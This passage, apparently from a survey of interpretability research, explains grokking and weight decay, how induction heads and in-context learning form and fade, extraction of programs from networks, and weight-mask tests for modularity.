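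Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can apply these measures to earlier stages of training only in retrospect, because the measures depend on the key frequencies, which researchers get from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

### Why weight decay favours the better solution

A network that has memorised its training pairs can still lower its loss by giving the right answers even higher scores. This requires larger weights, but weight decay shrinks them. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the outcome depends on a circuit's *efficiency*, which is how high a score it produces for a given overall size of its weights.

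Suppose a memorising circuit and a trigonometric circuit have separate weights and together must give each right answer a score of 10. In a simple two-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies both the score and the sum of the squared weights by four, so the two grow in proportion. Suppose each unit of score requires 1 unit of squared weights in the trigonometric circuit and 4 in the memorising one. The memorising circuit alone would then need 40, and the trigonometric circuit alone would need 10. Moving a unit of score from the memorising circuit to the trigonometric one reduces the total by 3 without changing any answer on the training pairs, so a training penalty on squared weights favours moving all of it.

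Weight decay thus acts here as a rough substitute for a penalty on program length, because the more general method needs smaller weights.

The trigonometric method becomes more efficient than memorisation only with enough data. It handles new pairs without changes, while a memorising circuit must store each pair separately. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on enough data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the trigonometric networks did not. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than the trigonometric ones.

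There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two methods are equally efficient. Below it, weight decay should favour memorising, even in a network that already generalises. Varma and colleagues predicted this reversal, which they call *ungrokking*, and then produced it. They trained networks to perfect accuracy on the full table of sums modulo 113, then continued training them on only part of it. Every remaining example was still consistent with the trigonometric method, but when the part was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from near perfect to near zero. The drop occurred at the same dataset size regardless of the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted.

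They also looked for *semi-grokking*, in which the two circuits are so evenly matched that a network settles at a middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs showed it clearly, all with dataset sizes chosen to make it likely. Semi-grokking is possible under the theory but doesn't have to occur, so it supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. The million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks did not grok when weight decay was simply removed, but some did when it was replaced with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does. The length of the delay also needs explaining, and *The Norm-Separation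 Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still describes it as a question that earlier work left unresolved.

### Does cleanup erase the memorised solution?

Cleanup counts as erasure only if the network would need about as much training to memorise the pairs again as it needed the first time. The available evidence suggests erasure but isn't conclusive. At the end of training, removing the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, so the rest of the network no longer produced useful answers. But this test measures only the outputs, and a weakened memory could remain in the weights with little effect on those outputs.

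Nanda and colleagues used weight decay that shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent per epoch, which gives a rough idea of how much could survive. If nothing else acted on a weight, about 1 per cent of it would remain after the 4,600 epochs of cleanup ($0.999^{4600}\approx0.01$), and less than a trillionth by the end of training. Stopping early could therefore leave a suppressed memory that longer training would erase. The calculation covers only weights that served memorisation alone, and training may have repurposed others.

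However, in the simplified model of Varma and colleagues, weight decay may leave the less efficient circuit with less weight instead of removing it completely, depending on how fast scores grow as weights grow. Suppose the two circuits from the earlier illustration have one layer instead of two. Doubling the weights then only doubles the score, so the squared weights grow with the square of the score. If the trigonometric circuit supplies a score of $G$ and the memorising circuit a score of $M$, the total weight penalty is $G^2+4M^2$. For a combined score of 10, the penalty is now smallest at $G=8$ and $M=2$, where it is 80, compared with 100 for the trigonometric circuit alone. Weight decay would then leave a fifth of the score with the memorising circuit, however long training continued.

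Relearning time would be a better test. Researchers could block the trigonometric circuit in a fully trained network, then retrain one copy on the old training pairs and another on an equal number of new pairs. If the first copy learned faster, some memory of the old pairs must have survived. A similar test could show how much of the trigonometric circuit is left after ungrokking.

### Delays without algorithms, and algorithms without delays

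Grokking is not a reliable sign that a network has discovered an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in much simpler statistical models, including linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of its inputs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, linked the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. They used this link to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

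Networks can also learn the algorithm without delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, the networks generalised immediately and used the same trigonometric method. Networks trained to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step, also showed no gap between training and test loss. When limited to 700 examples, such networks grokked. The delay therefore seems to depend on training repeatedly on a small dataset. Evidence for an algorithm has to come from inside the network.

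### Turning trained networks into code

Working out the modular addition circuit took a lot of manual work. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate such work with MIPS, a method that turns a trained network into a Python program. They applied it to *recurrent neural networks*, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each item to the next.

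The method first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights in ways meant to preserve accuracy, for example by rounding any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Next, it checks whether the hidden states form clusters, which could represent bits, or a regular grid, which could represent whole numbers. If they do, a lookup table can give the next state for each combination of state and input, and the method searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

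When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, enough to encode two bits. One bit was the digit to output and the other was the digit to carry. The resulting program added column by column, the usual method, and Michaud and colleagues formally verified that it was correct for all binary numbers.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Nearly half of the 32 tasks MIPS solved only required copying, adding or subtracting numbers in a list. MIPS failed on many tasks that look only slightly harder than ones it solved. It could extract addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8, and addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. It also failed to extract programs that find the smallest or largest number so far.

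Michaud and colleagues describe two main reasons the method failed. Sometimes the hidden states were nearly discrete, but noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. A person could still see the pattern, but the formula search required an exact match. In other tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information in continuous quantities, which the method could not handle.

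These failures are therefore poor evidence that the networks contained no program. The score of 32 out of 62 also doesn't measure how often networks in general contain readable programs, because the researchers left out every task their networks could not learn perfectly and used the smallest networks they could find. The published version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents the method as a proof of concept.

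*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates small transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. The translation reproduces the network's behaviour exactly under a simplifying assumption about one of the network's scaling operations, and the method can often reduce the translation to a short, readable program. *Weights to Code* (2026) also extracts readable programs, but from a specially designed model, the Discrete Transformer. The RASP results are direct evidence that some transformers learn simple algorithms, but they come from small models trained on formal problems.

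### How much carries over to larger models

Parts of the trigonometric method appear in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes their internal representation of a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 37 and 47 share a position on the circle with period 10 because they end in the same digit. The period of 100 is less certain than the others because the researchers chose it partly on the grounds that people write numbers in base 10. The similarity is striking because these models learned ordinary addition from text, not modular addition from a table. But the similarity doesn't show that they first memorised sums and later removed what they had memorised.

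Training conditions are also very different. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was trained on each training pair 40,000 times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that a large language model is trained on most of its text about once. The model's data also comes from many sources, and its abilities can develop in different ways and at different times. There is no single point when it has memorised all its data but has yet to generalise, so researchers have had to redefine grokking before looking for it in these models.

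Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, tracked when a model had been exposed to particular material and tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. They found delayed generalisation for five kinds of grammatical rule. After the delay, directions in the model's activations also better predicted whether a sentence was grammatical. This is evidence that rules can emerge late in ordinary pretraining, though a delay alone doesn't show that the model discarded what it had memorised.

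Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in large models too, but without the same sharp transition. In modular addition, a network has one inefficient solution that it learns quickly and one efficient solution that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. Predicting text requires spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they form. If so, cleanup in a large model would be spread over many circuits and much of training, and a sudden improvement on a test would not reliably show when it happened.

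## How learned circuits depend on and compete with one another during training

In the illustration of weight decay, the memorising and trigonometric circuits had separate weights. Circuits in a transformer often share parts, so one circuit can help another to form and later take its place. Researchers have studied this most closely in the two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences.

### How induction heads form

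Researchers call the first head in this circuit a *previous-token head* and the second, which sits in a later layer, an *induction head*. Together they predict that B will follow the sequence A B … A. The rule works for any A and B, even if the two never occurred together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured *in-context learning*, the use of earlier text to predict what comes next, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was less than 0.15 lower. By 5 billion tokens the gap was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A gap of that size corresponds to giving the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads appeared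 in the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

After induction heads formed, models were better at completing repeated names but worse at some other predictions. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there, as one would expect from a rule that copies what followed "Mrs" earlier.

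To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that any head could find a position by the token before it, without help from another layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mainly about timing, with only 15 snapshots per model, and some broader ability to combine layers could have emerged at the same time.

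The timing also varies. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that induction circuits reached their final size after about 6 billion tokens on one dataset and 20 to 23 billion on another. The sudden improvement doesn't need a special batch of data either. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the examples in the critical period.

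### Supplying one part while the rest learns

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked inside the circuit for the cause of the jump in accuracy. They trained transformers with two attention layers on examples that each show two labelled handwritten characters, then another instance of one of them for the network to label. The labels change at random between examples, so the network has to read them from the context. For a long time it only guessed between the two labels shown and was right half the time, before its accuracy jumped to 99.99 per cent.

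Their method, *clamping*, holds chosen activations at set values throughout training while gradient descent trains the rest of the network. They could, for example, supply a perfect previous-token head from the first step. Clamping shows how having one part affects the way the others are learned, whereas ablating parts of a finished network only shows which ones it uses.

A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why this might reveal the cause of a jump. Suppose a circuit's output is the product of three parts, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which should reach 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then raises $a$ at a rate proportional to

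$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. While the other parts are weak, improving $a$ barely affects the loss, so all three grow slowly at first and then rise quickly together. When the other two are clamped at 1, $a$ closes a fixed share of the remaining distance at each step, so there is no plateau. A smooth learning curve under clamping therefore suggests that only one part remains to be learned.

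| Supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth |
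| The previous-token step and matching | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits must work together: one records the previous token, one matches the new character to that record, and one copies the label to the output. Copying was mostly missing from earlier accounts. The experiments do not establish a fixed order in which the three must form, but a delay in any of them can delay the whole circuit. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, adding more labels slowed copying but not matching, and both changes delayed the jump.

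The researchers also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. It still learned the task, whichever head they chose, but more slowly. In the network trained with all heads active, the strongest head could reach about 98 per cent accuracy alone, and the other seven together could do the same without it. Removing one head at a time would therefore have made hardly any of them seem to matter. The network had several overlapping copies of the function, so no single head was the module.

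These parts were not interchangeable between networks. When Singh and colleagues froze a trained first layer into a new network, the rest of the network learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. This is probably because each network stores the previous token along its own directions in the residual stream, and later layers have to read from those directions. Unlike subroutines in a program, these heads had an interface that developed with them during training.

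Complete circuits can also help or hinder one another. A three-layer transformer with one head per layer has three possible pairs of heads that could form an induction circuit. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the starting weights affected which pair formed the circuit. The outcome shifted gradually with the starting weights when two circuits shared a head, but switched sharply when they conflicted.

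### An ability that appears and then fades

In the clamping experiments, only in-context learning could solve the task. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a similar task, but each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either read the label from the context or memorise it. To test for in-context learning, they relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless.

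A 12-layer transformer first learned to use the context and then gradually lost the ability. Its training loss kept falling, so the loss alone would not have revealed the decline. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, while most runs in this study lasted 50 million steps.

Wider networks retained the ability better, but deeper ones did not. Extra width helped networks that had to memorise, but did not consistently help those that had to use the context. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that width helped by reducing competition for space in the residual stream.

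A moderate penalty on squared weights stopped in-context learning from fading for the length of the training runs, but too strong a penalty brought the fading back. This fading is the reverse of grokking, in which a general method replaces a memorised one. The effect of the moderate penalty fits the same efficiency explanation as grokking if in-context learning needs smaller weights.

They did not test large language models. Many classes and moderately uneven frequencies delayed the fading, and ordinary language has both, so large models may not have trained long enough to show it. The effect also occurs outside labelling tasks. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that a model learned to complete analogies and then gradually got worse at it.

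### What the later strategy reuses

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer network small enough to analyse in detail. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network had memorised the label for each character but could use this memory only if the label appeared in the context. The network favoured the correct label over the other one 98.7 per cent of the time when the correct label appeared beside the wrong character, but it was correct in only 0.08 per cent of cases when that label was absent.

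Swapping labels shows which strategy determines the network's answer. Suppose character X always had label 24 in training and Y had 25. The test prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network must then label X. In-context learning gives 25, and the hybrid strategy gives 24. During training, the network switched from the in-context answer to the hybrid one.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch and went on copying labels to the output. In the first layer, heads that had attended from each label to the preceding character began attending to the label itself. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training. The combined network behaved as the original had at the earlier point, except at the very start of training. The second-layer weights had thus served both strategies, one after the other.

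So half of the earlier strategy survives. Restoring the old first layer brings back in-context learning, but that layer has to come from a saved copy. Relearning would be a fairer test, and one experiment comes close. On data that only in-context learning can solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, while a network given the final second layer and output weights, held fixed, learned quickly. The surviving half therefore greatly speeds up learning. But nobody retrained the complete final network, whose first layer now has a different function, so the time it would need is unknown.

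The head start can also disappear. The researchers trained another network only on data that suited the hybrid strategy and took its second layer at various points in training. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences could support in-context learning, but earlier and later ones could not. A shared part can evidently become too specialised for a function it could once have served.

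They wrote a small model of this mixture of cooperation and competition:

$$\mathcal{L}=(E_1+\mu)\,E_2+\alpha\,\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

$E_1$ is the error of in-context learning, which uses parts $a$, $b$ and $c$. $E_2$ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which uses $d$ with the same $b$ and $c$. The last term penalises having $a$ and $d$ together. If each error is 1 when its strategy is missing and 0 when it is perfect, then with the paper's value of $\mu = 0.1$, in-context learning alone leaves a loss of 0.1 and the hybrid strategy alone leaves none. But $d$ contains 160 numbers and $a$ only 20, so $a$ forms first. As $d$ slowly grows, it drives $a$ back to zero and leaves $b$ and $c$ in place.

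If $\mu$ were zero, the faster strategy would last. To approximate this condition, the researchers made matching easier by showing exactly the same drawing in the context and the question. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

In-context learning might fade without competition between separate circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, much as $1+x$ approximates $e^x$ when $x$ is small. The network learns the simple terms first and loses the ability as it learns later ones. On this account, there was never a separate module that could survive. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), removing memorised information from a transformer that had lost in-context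 learning closed about half the gap to its best earlier performance. That result fits either explanation, because the removal could have uncovered an old circuit or stripped away the later terms. The change of role in the first-layer heads is more specific evidence of competition, at least in that small network.

### Switching off a circuit before it forms

Singh and colleagues also tried to prevent in-context learning in the 2025 network by stopping every first-layer head from attending to the previous token throughout training. In-context learning never formed, but the hybrid strategy developed almost normally.

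Blocking particular heads was much less effective. Removing three first-layer heads near the ability's peak reduced in-context learning to chance. But when the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, in-context learning still formed, only slightly later, using other heads. Ablation had correctly identified the heads the trained network needed, but other heads could have learned to do the same job. Because this training began from scratch, it doesn't show how quickly a finished network would find a replacement.

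A circuit can also move without any intervention. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learned agreement early in training. Information about whether the subject was singular or plural travelled mainly through a head in layer 15 at first, and later through one in layer 13. A gate fitted to the earlier head would have missed much of the later circuit, even though the behaviour was the same.

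### Capabilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

A network can also have a working capability that its usual inputs don't activate. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary instructions, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did.

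The researchers then tried two other ways to obtain the image. They either added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal activations or exaggerated the colour in the instruction, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). From about step 6,000 of training, both methods worked in all five runs.

The same interventions failed earlier in training, so they could not have supplied the missing ability by themselves. Park and colleagues also took the component that interprets instructions from a finished model and put it into earlier versions. Those versions could draw small blue circles from about the same training step at which the other methods began to work. The rest of the network had therefore learned to combine size and colour before ordinary instructions could make it do so.

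The gap can last much longer. In a test with photographs of celebrities, a model never learned to produce women with hats from ordinary instructions in 2 million training steps, but after roughly 500,000 steps it could produce them when researchers changed its internal activations. However, the researchers knew which concept they wanted and could calculate a direction for it, which someone looking for an unknown capability could not do.

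Probes can also find early signs of a capability, but they provide weaker evidence because the probe may have learned part of the task itself. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which acknowledges this limitation, trained probes on eight tasks and could read the right answer from the activations before the models could produce it. The experiments by Park and colleagues avoided this problem because the model itself had to draw the circle.

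## Testing for modules with weight masks

Removing heads one at a time can miss a function that several of them can perform. Csordás and colleagues used masks to test many weights together, and looked for both specialisation and reuse. They froze a trained network, searched for a small set of weights that could perform one function on its own, and inverted the mask to test the remaining weights.

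### Learning a mask

They masked weights rather than neurons because two functions can pass through the same neuron but use different weights, so a shared neuron does not necessarily mean a shared computation.

Nobody can try every mask, since even a network with 300 weights has about $10^{90}$ of them. Gradient descent can't search for zeros and ones directly, because it makes small changes to continuous values. Csordás and colleagues therefore gave each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. Each $l_i$ starts at about 2.2, which gives a probability of 90 per cent.

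At each training step, a random draw decides which weights stay. For each weight, the method draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s_i=\sigma\left(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\right)$$

The mask value $b_i$ is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5, which keeps the weight, and 0 otherwise, which removes it. The network computes its answer with the masked weights $w_ib_i$, but the update to $l_i$ uses the slope of the smooth value $s_i$, because a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope. The mask is binary because a smooth mask, though simpler, could rescale the weights and so create a new function instead of finding one that training had produced.

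Mask training minimises

$$\text{loss on the chosen function}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

The second term is a sparsity penalty that pushes every $l_i$ down at the same rate, so a weight stays in the mask only if removing it would raise the loss enough to offset the penalty. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability ends above one half.

If $\alpha$ is too small, the masks keep unnecessary weights, and two functions seem to share more weights than they do. If $\alpha$ is too large, the masks remove weights that the functions need. Csordás and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by training a mask on the whole task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy began to fall, and then reducing it slightly. The overlap between masks also changes with the size of the network, so they relied mainly on the network's accuracy with the mask applied and with its inverse applied.

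### Two functions, or one function twice

In the first task, a network adds or multiplies two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying which. Both operations use the same input and output neurons, which encourages them to share weights. In the second task, the network computes $a+b$ and $c+d$, again modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One adder could serve both sums. The researchers gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, because it uses each layer only once per pass and couldn't run both sums through one adder at the same time. They also tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

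With all their weights, the networks performed almost perfectly. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the first function and then on the second, with some weights removed. Guessing would score about 1 per cent.

| Task | Weights kept | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Addition mask | 100, 0 | 100, 3 |
| Addition, multiplication | All but the addition mask | 13, 69 | 2, 6 |
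| Addition, multiplication | All but the multiplication mask | 20, 17 | 1, 2 |
| First sum, second sum | First-sum mask | 100, 1 | 100, 1 |
| First sum, second sum | All but the first-sum mask | 20, 94 | 2, 100 |

The 94 per cent score is the strongest evidence against reuse. If both sums had used one adder, the first-sum mask would have contained it, and removing those weights would have ruined the second sum too. The networks had instead learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, which is specialisation without reuse. The 1 per cent score is weaker evidence because the first-sum mask also drops the connections from $c$ and $d$, so the second sum would fail even if the adder were shared.

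The networks separated addition from multiplication less cleanly than they separated two copies of one function. Removing the addition weights from the LSTM reduced its accuracy on multiplication to 6 per cent, so addition was not a module in that network. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depended mainly on whether functions had the same inputs and outputs, and less on whether they did the same thing.

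With the addition mask applied, the feedforward network usually added when it was instructed to multiply. The mask worked as a switch that overrode the instruction, which becomes important in networks designed to have removable modules. The masked LSTM mostly gave answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

### Why networks repeat themselves

Because the method rarely found sharing, Csordás and colleagues checked whether it could detect sharing at all. They copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that the hidden layers (those between input and output) couldn't distinguish the pairs. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers, which shows that the method can detect a shared adder.

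They suggest that networks duplicate functions because routing data is hard to learn. To reuse an adder, a network must deliver $c$ and $d$ to it in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send the answer to a different place. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that move a number also transform it. Learning addition again may be easier than learning to match the two representations. The copying experiment fits this explanation, because one adder could serve both pairs once the connections matched. However, the experiment doesn't measure how hard the routing is to learn.

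In another test, a network learned to classify handwritten digits under 11 different shufflings of the pixels, one after another. Only the first layer has to change to undo a shuffle, so the network could have reused all the later layers, but training did little to encourage this. While the network had free capacity, it shared less than 20 per cent of the weights in those layers. It shared much more when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for the weights already in use.

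Transformers have a partial solution, because attention moves data between positions and every position uses the same weights. One layer could compute $a\times b$ and $c\times d$ with a single multiplier. But in $a\times b\times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer with different weights. A standard transformer must therefore learn some functions more than once.

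### Backup copies

Removing the weights that a mask selects may not erase the function. In one version of the double-addition test, Csordás and colleagues removed the first-sum weights from the hidden layers but left the first and last layers intact, and accuracy was still around 90 per cent on both sums. When the first and last layers kept only the connections in a mask for the whole task, the feedforward network's accuracy on the first sum was only 7 per cent.

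The researchers suggest that the network contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition, though they could not fully explain the result. A mask therefore identifies one sufficient set of weights, and there may be others. Deleting only the hidden weights in the mask could leave another working subnetwork in place.

### Weights for particular cases

If networks don't reuse functions, they may also fail to apply a rule to new combinations. SCAN is a collection of artificial commands that a network must translate into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks that have never seen "jump" combined with other words usually fail on such combinations. They might fail only because they had too little evidence about "jump", so Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command.

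They then trained masks on a set of commands that included "jump" alone and other actions in combinations. If the networks had a general rule for "twice", the masks should have kept it, because the other actions needed it. Instead, the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the last-layer weights for the output JUMP. They found a similar drop in a transformer trained on school-level mathematics when they learned the mask from easy problems and tested it on hard ones.

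These networks evidently had weights for particular combinations. It is less certain that they lacked a general rule, because the sparsity penalty favours the solution with the fewest weights. If a network contained both a general rule and shortcuts that handled the remaining commands with fewer weights, the mask might discard the rule. The masked networks also did better on the missing combinations than networks never trained on those combinations, so something general may have survived the masking.

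Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while keeping the connections to the tenth class's output. In a small network, accuracy on the tenth class fell by 40 to 60 per cent. In the much deeper ResNet-110, it fell by nearly 100 per cent for some classes. Accuracy on the other nine classes changed little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, the small network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The classes therefore seemed to share some features but also to have their own weights.

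### Taking one task apart

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) asked whether networks divide a single task into parts. They trained image networks to find which of four pictures broke a rule that the other three followed. One rule required one shape to be inside another and touching it. A network could learn separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or a single template for the combination. A second rule combined "inside" with the number of shapes, and a third combined "contact" with the number of shapes.

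Each of the two language tasks gave the network four sentences. In one task, the network had to find the sentence whose subject and verb did not both have the required number, singular or plural. In the other, it did the same for a reflexive pronoun, such as "themselves", and the noun it referred to.

After training a network on a combined rule, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask to isolate a subnetwork for one part of the rule, such as "inside". They then tested on two sets of puzzles. In the first, the exception broke only the "inside" condition, and in the second, only the "contact" condition. If the network had separate parts, the "inside" subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the network without it should do better on the second. If the network had learned only a combined template, each should do equally well on both sets.

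The researchers tested two image classifiers, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language transformer. They left out a vision transformer because it never learned the tasks well enough. Across 16 combinations of network, rule and part, every subnetwork did significantly better on its own part than on the other. The removal test gave a statistically significant difference in only 8. In ResNet50, for example, the weights for "contact" were removable when the rule combined contact with number, but the network seemed to compute number more diffusely.

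These subnetworks were not always small. One mask for "contact" kept about 8 million of the 19 million weights it could remove. Many masks covered only the later layers, so their subnetworks shared all the earlier layers.

BERT-Small separated the grammatical parts more reliably when it started from pretrained weights. In one pretrained model, the mask for identifying whether a subject was singular kept only about 8,600 of 12.8 million weights, while every mask for the same task in the models trained from scratch kept more than 320,000. The task was simple, since the subject was always the second word. Pretraining gave ResNet50 no clear benefit, but the researchers had pretrained it only on images from the puzzles, so the difference might come from the pretraining data rather than from language versus vision.

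### Why the two papers seem to disagree

The two papers mostly answer different questions, although *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes earlier results like these as mixed evidence. Csordás and colleagues tested whether a network uses the same weights when it needs one function twice, while Lepori and colleagues tested whether different functions within one task have separate weights. A network could have separate parts for "inside" and "contact" and still learn a new copy of each wherever it needed one.

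The picture puzzles could not have tested reuse, because the researchers designed the networks to apply the same weights to all four pictures. There is still a real disagreement about SCAN. Lepori and colleagues point out that nobody had searched the SCAN networks for a specific subroutine such as "repeat", so the earlier results don't show that it was missing.

### Masks on untrained networks

The most serious problem for both studies is that a mask can create a function the network never learned. Suppose an input reaches an output through four random weights, 0.7, −1.2, 1.9 and 0.4. Together they multiply the input by 1.8. A mask that keeps only the last two multiplies it by 2.3, although no one trained the network to do that. In a network with millions of weights, choosing which to keep is a powerful form of training. Csordás and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Zhou and colleagues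 in which masks alone made randomly weighted networks perform well above chance.

Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated their procedure on untrained networks. They again found subnetworks that could do one part of the task but not the other. For ResNet50, the results of the subnetwork test did not differ significantly between trained and untrained networks for any of the six parts tested. The result of 16 out of 16 is therefore weak evidence that training produced the modules.

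The removal test was more informative. Removing the selected weights from an untrained ResNet50 reduced performance on both parts to chance, and in an untrained BERT-Small it often harmed the wrong part. Removal results differed significantly between trained and untrained networks in 7 of 10 cases, including all four for BERT-Small. In ResNet50, neither part of the rule that combined "inside" and "contact" passed.

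Even this comparison favours the trained networks somewhat. For each trained network and part, Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 mask settings and chose the one that gave the most modular removal result on a validation set. They reused those settings on the untrained networks without a new search. The results show that some masks can separate the parts, but they don't show that most reasonable masks would.

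Csordás and colleagues used a different check, applying a trained mask to roughly half of a network's layers and leaving the others unmasked. If the mask had created a new computation, the two halves should no longer have worked together. Accuracy usually fell only a little. The exception was the large feedforward network on double addition, the same kind of network that produced the 94 per cent result. A smaller version and the LSTM both passed, which makes the LSTM's result more secure.

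Masks were also fairly repeatable. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, 93 per cent of the weights in either mask were in both. In a ResNet50 that Lepori and colleagues examined, three masks for "inside" agreed on at least 96 per cent in every layer, but three for "number" agreed on only 13 to 52 per cent. The "number" masks may have differed because several sets of weights worked. High agreement does not prove that a mask has found a real module, since a method could produce the same artificial solution every time.

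### Looking for modules without naming them first

Masks can test only functions that researchers have already named. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it. They divided each network into 12 groups and calculated

$$\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

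where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the connections that leave group $i$, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the total strength of all connections to its neurons. Dividing the sum by 12 gives the average share of connection strength that leaves a group. In their untrained feedforward networks the sum was about 10.3, or 86 per cent.

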